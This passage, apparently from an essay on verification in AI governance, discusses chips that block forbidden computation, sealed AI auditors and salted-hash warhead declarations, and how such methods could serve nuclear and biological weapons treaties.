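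*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues for chips that would prevent forbidden work, because a data centre keeps no physical trace of it. If the chips blocked forbidden programs, no council would need to vote on a penalty. The parties would still have to write the rules into the chips beforehand and decide who could change them, and a government that disliked the result could make its own chips.

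### What weapons treaties could borrow

The sealed AI auditor and the chip that its maker can locate or disable after sale are the most likely to be new. Signed records, supplier controls and hidden-data proofs have older counterparts, although digital equipment has made some of them much cheaper to use at scale. Several of these methods could be useful outside AI.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It did not count tactical weapons or warheads in storage. The two governments could each list every warhead and its location, hash each entry separately and exchange only the hashes. They could then reveal a few randomly chosen entries each year for inspectors to check. Each entry would need a long random number added before hashing, since otherwise the other side could hash likely locations and look for matches. Nuclear researchers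 proposed this kind of scheme before AI researchers took up similar methods, but trials in data centres would show both governments how well it works.

The Biological Weapons Convention might gain more from a sealed AI auditor, which would address the concern about trade secrets that the United States raised in 2001. The auditor could compare a vaccine factory's purchases, staff records and production logs with the government's declarations, and report only whether they agreed. The 2025 American proposal left open whose model to trust, and both sides would have to examine the auditor before it entered the factory to settle that question. The auditor could not detect undeclared laboratories.

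Some of this exchange has begun. Kowitt and colleagues mention a recent study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines deep learning with a zero-knowledge method for verifying warheads. The study builds on earlier work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.
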